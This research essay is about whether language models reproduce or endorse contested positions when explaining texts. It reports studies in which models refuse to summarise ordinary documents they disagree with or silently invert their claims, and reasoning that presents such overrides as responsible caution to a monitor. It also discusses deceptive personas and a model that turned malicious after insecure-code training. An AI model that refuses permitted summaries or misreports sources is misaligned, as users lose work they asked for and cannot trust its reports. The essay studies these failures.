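# Reproduction and endorsement in language models' explanations of contested positions

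## Reporting a position, giving its reasons, and endorsing it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people often ask them to summarize or explain an opinion column, a court judgment or a philosophy paper. Many of these texts defend a contested position, meaning a view on which informed people disagree, such as the view that the state should make people vote. Contested positions differ from disputed facts, where a text denies the settled answer to a question, as when a pamphlet denies that the earth is round.

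A model that explains a text defending a contested position might be repeating the author's claims, showing that it has picked up the author's reasons and how they fit together, or putting the claims forward as true. We can usually tell which of these a colleague is doing because we know her and can watch how she argues at other times. For a model, we mostly have its words, which could be the same in all three cases.

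### One essay and four explanations of it

Suppose a newspaper prints this short essay, which is invented and whose factual claims may or may not hold:

> Voting should be compulsory. Where the law requires people to vote, more of them do, and nobody who has looked at the figures disputes it. I suspect, but cannot prove, that parties then give more attention to poorer citizens, because those citizens now turn up. We already make people sit on juries because a verdict needs a cross-section of the public behind it, and an election needs one just as much. A fine for not voting does hurt a poor household more than a rich one, and I have no full answer to that.

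A model asked to explain the essay could write any of the following.

1. Own voice: "Voting should be compulsory. It raises turnout, and it probably makes parties attend to poorer citizens. People already owe jury service, and voting is the same kind of duty. Fines do hit the poor hardest, which is a real cost."
2. Attributed conclusion: "The author argues that voting should be compulsory."
3. Attributed reconstruction: "The author argues that voting should be compulsory. Her main ground is that compulsion raises turnout, which she treats as beyond dispute. She adds, as a suspicion only, that parties then attend more to poorer citizens. She compares voting with jury duty: both need a cross-section of the public, and the law already compels one of them. She concedes that fines hurt the poor most and claims no full answer."
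4. Attributed reconstruction with a marked assessment: the same text, followed by "Assessment: the jury comparison is weaker than the author suggests. A jury trial cannot go ahead without jurors, while an election can go ahead on a low turnout."

The own-voice explanation addresses whether voting should be compulsory and why. It attributes nothing, so the speaker is responsible for all of it. The attributed conclusion is a report, a statement of what a named source says, and a reader learns only the author's conclusion from it. A reconstruction also gives her reasons, how they support the conclusion, and how sure she is of each. From it, a reader can work out that her case would be only slightly weaker if her suspicion about parties proved wrong, but much weaker if turnout didn't rise. The assessment addresses how good the argument is.

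None of the four shows whether the model agrees with the author. Many summaries, including abstracts and study guides, omit attribution by convention, so a model asked for "the essay in four lines" may produce the own-voice text and still say it opposes compulsory voting when someone asks. Including attribution doesn't show that the model disagrees, either, because a competent explainer should write the same reconstruction whether they love the proposal or think it tyrannical.

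The reconstruction is also weak evidence that the model understood the argument. The essay contains signposts such as "I suspect" and "It is true that", and a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase that kept them would look much like a reconstruction.

The marked assessment seems to be better evidence of what the model endorses, but there the model criticises only one step of the argument, and someone can find the jury comparison weak and still want the law. A model can also write praise under the heading "Assessment" for one user and criticism for another. Asking the model directly what it thinks gives useful evidence, but the view it states may also be one it is reproducing without endorsing.

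### Use, mention and commitment

Philosophers of language have long distinguished using words from mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give "Bananas have a peel" as an example of use, since the word refers to the fruit, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters" and "Dan said 'Bananas'" as examples of mention. The last example is a mention because they count attributed language as mention. On that broad reading, the own-voice explanation uses the words "voting should be compulsory", and the other three explanations mention them.

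On a common account, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to giving reasons for it if asked and to withdrawing it if it turns out to be false. Attribution changes what she is committed to. Someone who writes "The author argues that voting should be compulsory" must answer for the accuracy of the report, which doesn't depend on whether compulsory voting is a good idea. The report would be wrong if, for example, the author wanted a holiday on polling day and no compulsion.

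The choice of reporting verb can commit the writer to the claim being reported. "Shows", "proves" and "points out" do this, whereas "argues", "claims", "maintains" and "suggests" do not. Adding a denial reveals the difference. "She argues that compulsion raises turnout, but it doesn't" makes sense, but the same sentence with "shows" contradicts itself, so a writer who uses "shows" has endorsed the premise even if the report looks neutral. Some verbs hint at the writer's view without committing the writer to it. In the sample reconstruction above, "concedes" hints that fines really do hurt the poor most, and "claims" often hints at doubt. Adverbs can also signal endorsement, as in "as she rightly says".

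Gligorić and colleagues note that whether people use or mention words doesn't fully determine whether they commit to a claim. People use words without committing themselves when they ask a question, and they can attribute a claim to someone else while endorsing it.

Older classifiers often failed to make even the simpler distinction between using words and mentioning them. In 2024 Gligorić and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 on 1,826 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text used hateful or misinforming language and the other was counterspeech, a reply that repeated some of that language in order to rebut it. The longest stretch of shared wording averaged 3.44 words. GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate, but it still mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 made that mistake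 in only 8% of the misinformation replies, but it also missed half of the genuine uses, so part of the difference between models came from which label each tended to give in unclear cases.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged counterspeech as hateful or false more often when it had confused use with mention (15.8%) than when it had told them apart (4.5%). Harder texts may have caused both kinds of error, though prompts that explained the distinction reduced them. The models tested are several generations old, and they were classifying other people's sentences. Keeping track of attribution while writing an explanation is a different skill, so these error rates don't carry over to it.

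A more radical doubt is whether models assert anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only given certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. They reject several replies, including one from externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as how a community uses a word. If they are right, the explanation in the model's own voice commits nobody to anything. But readers will still take that explanation as a claim about voting and the attributed version as a claim about an author, and may form different beliefs as a result, so the distinction still matters in practice.

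### Where the words come from

The way a language model produces text shows why wording is such weak evidence. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, combines and transforms these lists in a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and a low one on "banana". Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers the model computes internally are called its activations.

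Language models are trained in phases. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token in many passages, each time adjusting its parameters, the numbers that govern the computation, to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower data, usually conversations with a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without first training a separate model to predict raters' preferences.

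The training target is the output that training rewards or has the model imitate. If raters like attributed, even-handed summaries of political essays, fine-tuning will lead the model to write "the author argues" on political topics whatever else goes on inside it, and the phrase is evidence of what the raters prefer.

Researchers use probes to look past the wording. A probe is a small separate model that takes activations, not the prompt, as input and predicts some property of the text. Probes have recovered the board state from a model processing Othello moves. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this kind of work to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

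### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers who study summaries and researchers who study the insides of models use the word "faithful" differently. An explanation is faithful to the source when it reports what the text says, at the same strength. Changing the essay's "I suspect, though I cannot prove" to "she demonstrates" makes an explanation unfaithful in this sense, and a reader can catch the error by comparing it with the essay. An explanation is faithful to the computation when it describes what happens inside the model, which nobody can check by reading.

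Herrmann and Levinstein have the computational sense in mind when they imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for recommending one of them, when its recommendation depended on race or gender. In the voting case, suppose a user asks the model why it called the jury comparison weak, and the model answers that elections can go ahead with a low turnout. That may be a good reason to call the comparison weak, but it may not be why the model did so. The criticism might have come from a learned habit of finding one fault per essay.

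Either property can occur without the other. A model can reconstruct an author's position faithfully and then misdescribe how it wrote the reconstruction. It can also override the author's claim, changing it because the model disagrees with it or finds it unsafe, and then accurately report the change. Experiments have found overrides in models' summaries. In the second case, the model's report is faithful to its computation, but the explanation it describes is not faithful to the source.

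### What endorsement could mean for a model

When a person endorses a claim, they themselves treat it as true or right. Whether a model has a "self" that can do this is disputed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider dispute over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Three positions on whether a model has such a self matter most for explanations, because each implies a different measurement.

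#### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The underlying base model continues text, so when a hidden preamble to the chat describes a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would plausibly reply. It doesn't fully commit to one part, though, which the paper shows with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start. The paper concludes that "it is role-play all the way down" and that the base model has no authentic voice.

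On this view, the model has no opinion of compulsory voting apart from those of the characters it plays. The assistant character may favour it and a libertarian columnist produced by the same model may oppose it, and neither position shows the other to be a pretence. A character can still have more or less settled views, and Shanahan and colleagues describe behavioural checks for this. If a tester regenerates an answer many times, a character that is making things up will give answers that vary in meaning, while one with a settled view will give roughly the same answer. A deceptive character may also be consistent in any one context, so the tester has to change the context as well. For the essay, the tester would ask for a verdict fifty times, and then fifty more in a conversation where the user has mentioned campaigning for the law.

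The main objection to the role-play view is that Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, while the public uses fine-tuned ones. They acknowledge that the effect of fine-tuning on their picture is unclear and that the line between simulator and character may start to break down. If one character appears in nearly every conversation and its answers stay stable, calling it a role explains less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that internal representations and robust dispositions to act would suffice for beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, and treats the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial question. *AI Deception* (2023) defends talk of beliefs and desires on practical grounds, because it helps predict when a model will answer honestly. Even *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which keeps the role-play view, allows that role play differs little from authenticity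 in some narrow contexts, and that persistent memory and a longer life might reduce the difference for desires and selfhood.

#### The persona selection view

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to fine-tuned systems. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. On this view, asking whether a model endorses compulsory voting means asking how it represents the Assistant.

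Marks and colleagues' best evidence concerns how training generalises. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code unasked also began to say it wanted to harm people. Training on the same outputs did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. They explain that unrequested sabotage suggests a malicious speaker, while writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging assistant. On this view, the thing to measure is a trait. If the Assistant favours compulsory voting, the leaning should show up where nobody asked for an opinion, such as in advice to a town council on low turnout, and the internal features that are active when the model reads committed advocates might also be active when it gives that advice.

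One objection is that the persona may not fully explain the model's behavior, which Marks and colleagues discuss at length. At one extreme, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the underlying model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. One of their experiments is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona view. They wrote the user's side of a conversation, in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and let the model continue from "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads", the result that led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, its base model typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences appeared to affect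 the text even though the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations decide between the views. A test of endorsement should still include text outside the Assistant's turn, such as an unfinished news report about a vote on the law.

The view may also rule out too little. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect and immediately reversed itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying to portray a character to whom it had attached conflicting traits. That could be right, but it is hard to use inconsistent answers to refute a theory that can explain them as a character portrayed badly.

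#### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the question of characters and ask what properties would make it useful to call an internal state a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly track the truth.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording. A high reading for "voting should be compulsory" should go with a low one for "voting should not be compulsory".
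- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should draw on the state in deciding what to output. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

They exclude contested claims from the accuracy test, such as "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because nobody can mark the answers. The essay's conclusion is also a contested claim, so a researcher has to train the probe on settled facts and rely on uniformity for it to work on the conclusion. That transfer is fragile. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that scored over 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and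 60%.

Adding negations to the training set is easy, but it is harder to tell what a probe trained on settled facts has learned. Such facts are generally accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so the probe may have learned to detect one of those properties instead of truth. Testing for coherence won't always distinguish them, since "most Westerners believe this" can pass many of the same consistency checks as "this is true". Knowing which property the probe detects matters most on contested positions, where a claim can have one without the others. "Voting should be compulsory" is also a claim about what ought to be done, and a model might well represent approval of a policy differently from the truth of a sentence about Paris.

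The philosophical objection is that belief may not require an internal representation of this kind. On several accounts, including those that infer belief from behaviour, a stable pattern of choices and assertions is enough, and people successfully ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone could scan a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge these accounts but reply that models provide much less behavioural evidence than people do, while their internal workings are far easier to examine. That reply was stronger in 2024, before models routinely carried out long tasks with tools. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards call for probe readings together with interventions. The use standard matters most here, because if what a probe reads has no effect on any output, it can hardly count as endorsement.

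#### A working measure

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that claims about a model's beliefs are at best hard to establish and may be underdetermined, meaning that more than one answer could fit all the evidence. One problem they raise is that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, at least within the conversation. A model that writes "voting should be compulsory" after reading an essay that argues for it may therefore be repeating the author's view, or it may have been temporarily persuaded.

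In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets researchers study a model's apparent views without settling whether it genuinely believes anything. He also argues that the thing we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. If so, a tester who gets an explanation in one chat and asks for an opinion in a new one has questioned two different quasi-believers, and should ask for an opinion in both chats.

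Experimenters tend to settle for defining belief by how they measure it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses "belief" as shorthand for truth-probe readings combined with how often a model defends a claim under challenge and reasons from it elsewhere. Endorsement can be measured in much the same way, by what a model asserts, defends, reasons from and represents internally. These four measures can disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but barely changed the probe readings.

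## Does the explanation say what the source says?

A reader can check a summary against its source without knowing the model's opinions. If a model reports documents accurately when it agrees with them but alters the ones it disagrees with, its opinions are affecting its reports. A single altered summary doesn't establish this, since the model may have misread the text. To tell whether disagreement or misreading caused the changes, a researcher needs many pairs of documents that differ only in the claim they make.

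Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a set of 940 such pairs, called FaithConflict, in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Each document is about 264 words long and presents the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The researchers wrote templates with three slots for that conclusion, and the two versions of a document differ only in the claim that fills them. The confirming version uses a claim the researchers expected models to accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the opposing version uses one they expected models to reject, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs.

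The claims fall into ten categories, in three groups:

- Safety (386 pairs): health misinformation, scientific misinformation, and two categories of prejudiced claims about social groups.
- Facts and mathematics (248 pairs): one category of harmless factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, and two of mathematical errors.
- Subjective topics (306 pairs): politics, historical and moral questions, and open questions in science.

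Nearly all the safety, factual and mathematical pairs concern disputed facts. The subjective pairs come closest to contested positions. One document, for example, describes a study that concludes sex education should be abstinence-only.

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, some of them from successive training stages of one model. Nineteen came from the openly downloadable Llama, Tulu, OLMo, Gemma and Aya families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters ("8B" in a model's name means 8 billion). The other three were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The direct prompt asked only for a one-sentence summary.

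### Scoring the summaries

Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, read each summary beside its source and assigned it to one of eight types. The examples below are invented and follow the rubric's definitions. In each, the source is a document reporting that a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Output type | Example | Faithful to the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Yes |
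| Accurate report with a separate disclaimer | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |
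| Reframing | "This is a thought experiment about an Earth-centred universe." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |

The FaithRate is the percentage of summaries that belong to either of the acceptable types. The main measure compares it across the two versions:

FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

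Claude Sonnet 4.6 accurately summarised 931 of the 940 confirming documents (99.0%) and 627 of the 940 opposing ones (66.7%), so its FaithGap was 99.0 − 66.7 = 32.3 percentage points. It got only the confirming version right in 311 pairs and only the opposing version right in 7, which gives the same gap, (311 − 7) / 940 = 32.3%.

A positive gap is evidence that the model treats the opposing claims as wrong, since nothing else differs between the documents. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a model would score zero either if it had no opinions or if it had firm opinions but kept them out of its summaries.

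### Disputed facts

Under the direct prompt, every checkpoint reported confirming documents more accurately than opposing ones. The gap ranged from 3.8 points, for a version of Tulu-3 8B fine-tuned without safety data, to Claude's 32.3. Even the smallest gap was too large to put down to chance. These are the gaps for seven of the checkpoints, in percentage points:

| Model | Safety | Facts and mathematics | Subjective topics | All |
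|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 63.4 | 21.0 | −1.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.9 | 18.6 | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 | 32.3 |

Larger models mostly had larger gaps. Zahraei and colleagues call this a reverse scaling law, which is a strong name for a comparison of two sizes in each of five families. Before preference optimisation, however, the larger Tulu-3 model had a smaller gap than the 8B one (4.2 against 6.3 points), and it had the larger gap only afterwards. Size alone can't explain that change, and the researchers' training experiments also point to preference optimisation.

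It's also unclear whether the trend continues in the newest models. The researchers queried the three non-family models in May 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. They tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a follow-up test, but left both out because the outputs were empty or unusable. They report no results for Google's Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer flagship models.

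The overall gap combines very different behaviours. After preference optimisation, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the opposing safety documents, so a reader of those summaries would think the documents said the opposite of what they actually say. Claude had a slightly larger overall gap, but it inverted only 1.3% of those documents and openly refused to summarise 46.6%. Across all topics, Claude failed to accurately report 313 opposing documents. About 182 of these failures were refusals, and at least 58 more were summaries with a visible correction at the end.

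A refusal leaves the reader without a summary, but it isn't an override because it doesn't misstate the source. Claude's direct summaries are therefore much less misleading than a 32-point gap suggests. The silent override that Zahraei and colleagues warn about was much more common in Tulu-3.

### What happened when models reasoned first

The researchers also asked each model to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. The gap grew for 17 of the 22 checkpoints, including Llama-3.1 70B, where it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. The gap shrank in all four preference-optimised Tulu-3 checkpoints.

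The FaithGap alone does not show that Claude's accuracy fell sharply on both versions. Accuracy dropped from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming documents and from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing ones, while the gap barely changed, ending at 32.1 points.

To see how the models arrived at altered summaries, Zahraei and colleagues had the judge classify what Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote while reasoning about opposing documents. They distinguished seven patterns. A model could:

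- discuss the document neutrally and report it;
- say that the claim was false and announce a correction;
- discuss the document's structure or style, never mention changing the claim, and change it anyway;
- argue that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy, and so shouldn't be reported as written;
- decide that the document was fiction or a hypothetical;
- work out the right answer itself and report that;
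- commit itself to an accurate summary and then fail to write one.

In 65.1% of cases, Claude argued that the document was untrustworthy. This rose to 96.7% when the document made a prejudiced claim about a social group. GPT-4o was neutral in 74.3% of cases, and its most common failure was to change the claim without saying so (13.4%). DeepSeek-V3 was neutral in 81.3% of cases. The model's reasoning almost never included a commitment to accuracy before an altered summary.

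Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern especially dangerous because a person monitoring the reasoning would see what looks like responsible caution. Claude's suspicion was partly right, since the researchers had made the documents up and the templates contained sweeping conclusions but no data. A careful human reader might notice that too. But the user had asked for a summary, and Claude often judged the document instead.

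The written reasoning is also model output, and it may not be faithful to the model's computation. We can therefore use the classification to describe what the models wrote before changing a claim, but not to determine why they changed it.

### Why contested positions came out differently

On subjective topics, the gap nearly vanished, averaging −0.4 points under the direct prompt and staying within 4 points of zero for every checkpoint. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest gap was 5.6 points, for Aya 32B. The accuracy rates are more informative than the gap here. Under the direct prompt, every checkpoint accurately reported at least 86.6% of the opposing subjective documents, and GPT-4o and Claude accurately reported more than 97%.

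Zahraei and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model overrides a source only when it is confident that the source is wrong. A person summarising a text in which the Sun orbits the Earth can easily see how to correct it, but has no obvious correction to make to a case for compulsory voting, even if they oppose the idea, because they know that informed people defend it.

The results for harmless errors fit this account. The average gap for facts and mathematics was 16.8 points, even though a wrong integral shouldn't trigger anything a model learned from safety training. The average gap for safety documents was 30.7 points, so danger or offensiveness seems to add to the effect of confidence.

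Training may instead have taught the models to report political and moral views even-handedly, whatever opinions they have, which would explain the summaries equally well. FaithConflict can't distinguish this from having no confident opinion. A low gap on contested positions is therefore a good sign that the reports are faithful, but very little evidence of what the model endorses.

The labels cause a further problem. It's fairly safe to assume which version of a disputed fact a model accepts, but the researchers had to guess which side it takes on a contested position. They labelled the claim that the multiverse is untestable speculation as confirming, and the claim that it is a scientific hypothesis supported by cosmology as opposing. A model might easily lean the other way, and the researchers don't mention asking the models. If they guessed wrong for some pairs, overrides in opposite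 directions would cancel out in the FaithGap.

This kind of cancellation may have happened on a small scale. After preference optimisation, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 5.6% of the opposing subjective documents and 5.9% of the confirming ones. These errors almost cancel out in the FaithGap, although each of those summaries said the opposite of what the document said. GPT-4o and Claude were so accurate on both versions under the direct prompt that cancellation can't have hidden many errors.

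Some of the subjective documents don't belong with contested positions. One calls the Armenian genocide a disputed claim that people exaggerate for political purposes, which denies a well-established fact.

Claude's good result on subjective topics also disappeared when it reasoned first. It accurately summarised 30.7% of the opposing subjective documents and about a third of the confirming ones, a gap of 2 points. Claude recast many of them as fiction, parody or thought experiments. Across all topics, it did this to 36.7% of the opposing documents and 30.9% of the confirming ones. Most of the other checkpoints were about as accurate on subjective topics as under the direct prompt, and GPT-4o reached 98.7% on the opposing documents.

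The form of the documents is probably part of the reason. They are written as studies, but no study can confirm that sex education ought to be abstinence-only, and a model that reasons about the text may well treat it as suspect. FaithConflict contains no ordinary opinion essays, and its documents assert their conclusions without arguing for them. An accurate summary of such a document shows that a model can restate a contested conclusion in a sentence, which is the minimum we would expect of an explanation.

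### Whether "claims" distorts a source

The rubric has a weakness that affects many of these figures. It counts a summary as hedging, and so as unfaithful to the source, if the summary replaces "confirmed" or "proved" with a verb such as "claims", "suggests" or "alleges". It also does this if the summary uses a phrase such as "according to the document" or "the passage states".

Some of these wordings do change what the source says. If a document says that a study proved something, "the study suggests" understates the claim. But "according to the document, a study proved it" keeps the claim at full strength and only attributes it to the document. Careful summarisers often write this way. The rubric is also inconsistent about such wordings. Its example of an acceptable summary with a disclaimer begins "The study claims", which would fail without the disclaimer.

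Zahraei and colleagues compared the judge with five human annotators, who labelled 100 summaries. The annotators' majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful to the source matched the judge's every time. Because the annotators used the same rubric as the judge, this agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric as people do, but not that the rubric correctly separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

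The published breakdowns make it possible to count every hedge as an accurate report and see what changes:

- GPT-4o's gap under the direct prompt falls from 20.5 to 14.9 points.
- The gap for Tulu-3 70B after preference optimisation falls only from 31.2 to 28.2 under the direct prompt, but from 26.1 to 16.4 with step-by-step reasoning.
- The gap for Llama-3.1 70B with step-by-step reasoning falls from 40.7 to below 25.

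This recount is too generous because some hedges do weaken the source, so the right figures lie somewhere between the two counts. The direct-prompt gaps hold up fairly well, but much of the damage attributed to step-by-step reasoning was an increase in words like "claims".

GPT-4o hedged in its summaries of 6.0% of the opposing documents and 0.4% of the confirming ones. If "claims" were just its normal way of attributing a statement, it should have used the word about equally often for both. A summary can therefore be accurate while its verb signals the model's doubt, and a reader who sees only that summary can't tell whether the verb signals doubt or just attributes the statement.

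The researchers also ran a test that removes the verbs. They gave each model a document and a claim, and the model had to pick a letter to indicate whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it, or did neither. Averaged over the 19 open models, the gap was 33.0 points on safety topics, 13.2 on facts and mathematics, and 0.8 on subjective topics. GPT-4o's overall gap was 22.5 points and Claude's was 37.2.

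The objection that a document which merely asserts a claim doesn't "support" it doesn't explain the gap, because it applies equally to the confirming version. The gap is the best evidence in the study that models misreport disputed facts because they disagree with them, and that the rubric didn't create the effect.

Two other formats gave broadly similar results. When the prompt asked what the study concluded about a topic, the average gaps for the open models were 30.6, 9.5 and 0.5 points across the same three groups. When the prompt asked for the conclusion in the document's own words, most open models had much smaller gaps, but Claude's was 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

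### Real posts

The researchers also asked seven models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of 4.6, to summarise 328 real posts from an existing dataset of health misinformation on Reddit. Under the direct prompt, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful to the source, as judged by the rubric.

Most of these failures were hedges. The rubric is hardest to defend when it counts hedges as failures, because "the poster claims" is the ordinary way to report a Reddit stranger's assertion that a remedy works. If hedges count as accurate, the failure rates drop to between 5.2% and 18.6%. Silent inversion, the most harmful failure on the templates, occurred twice in 4,592 responses.

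Step-by-step reasoning made all seven models more accurate on the real posts but usually widened the gap on the templates. This difference is a reason not to generalise from the templates to everyday use. Zahraei and colleagues describe the failure rates on real posts as a lower bound on how common the problem is. But the posts have no confirming versions, so there is no way to tell how many of the failures the models would have made without the disagreement.

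### Asking for accuracy

One remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. When Zahraei and colleagues added this instruction, accuracy on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o, from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude.

The instruction clearly lowered the scores of three of the fifteen models: Gemma-3 12B (by 6.6 points), Tulu-3 8B (5.2) and Llama-3.1 8B (2.1). The paper says it made five worse, but one of the other two didn't change and the other lost 0.3 points.

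Without the instruction, Gemma had often restated a prejudiced claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the rubric accepts. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma's accuracy on claims about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Because it could no longer disagree separately, it altered the claims themselves more often. An instruction that allows a marked note after the summary might work better, but the researchers didn't try one.

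The instruction didn't eliminate silent inversion, either. One document reported that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o, told to add no judgement of its own, wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this.

### An override direction in one model

Zahraei and colleagues also looked for the source of the overrides in the activations of Gemma-3 27B. We can picture the activations at one layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each of 82 pairs of safety documents, the researchers subtracted the point at the end of the confirming version from the point at the end of the opposing version, which gives an arrow from the confirming point to the opposing one. Since the two documents differ only in their claim, the arrow should reflect how the model handles the two claims differently.

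Most of the arrows pointed roughly the same way, and a single direction at layer 30 accounted for 75.6% of the variation among them. The researchers then ablated this direction, removing the part of the model's activations that lay along it, while the model summarised 30 opposing safety documents. Accurate summaries rose from 18 to 28. The model accurately reported 11 of the 12 documents it had previously misreported, but misreported one of the other 18.

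If this holds up, the model had the information it needed for an accurate summary, but part of its processing kept that information out of the output, so the misreports weren't failures of comprehension. Pushing the activations along a similar direction at layer 25 raised accuracy on 100 documents from 76.0% to 93.0%, although too strong a push ruined the effect.

The ablation result is fragile, however. The researchers say they chose the 30 documents from cases the model had misreported, yet they count 18 of the 30 as accurate before the ablation, so the selection and the test must have scored the summaries differently. The main count relied on keyword matching. When the judge model scored a smaller group of misreported documents, the ablation repaired only 4 of 6.

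The direction seems to reflect the difference between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it, rather than what the model believes. The researchers call it an override direction for this reason. When they looked at the words associated with it, they found "according" and its translations at one end and words such as "despite", "although" and "unfortunately" at the other. They didn't test it on subjective topics, where Gemma rarely altered anything.

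### Acknowledging a speaker's false belief

Sometimes the source of a claim is the person talking to the model. If a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", the right answer is yes, even if X is false. This is one of 13 tasks in KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). Their 2025 paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports results for 24 models on the benchmark's 13,000 questions.

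All 24 models had trouble acknowledging that a user held a belief when that belief was false. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true beliefs and 64.4% on false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Models lost marks on this task for disputing the claim when the question was only whether the user believed it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* mistakenly presented the result as a failure to correct false beliefs.

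The *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard gives an accuracy of 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own. Explaining an author's position is closer to the first kind of task, so the headline figures for first-person beliefs probably overstate how often models misstate an author's position.

They also depend heavily on wording. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models the first-person task with 18 expressions in place of "believe". As with the FaithGap, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. The gap was 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember".

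For "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points. That makes sense if the models were checking facts, because they would then more readily confirm a user's doubt when the claim is false.

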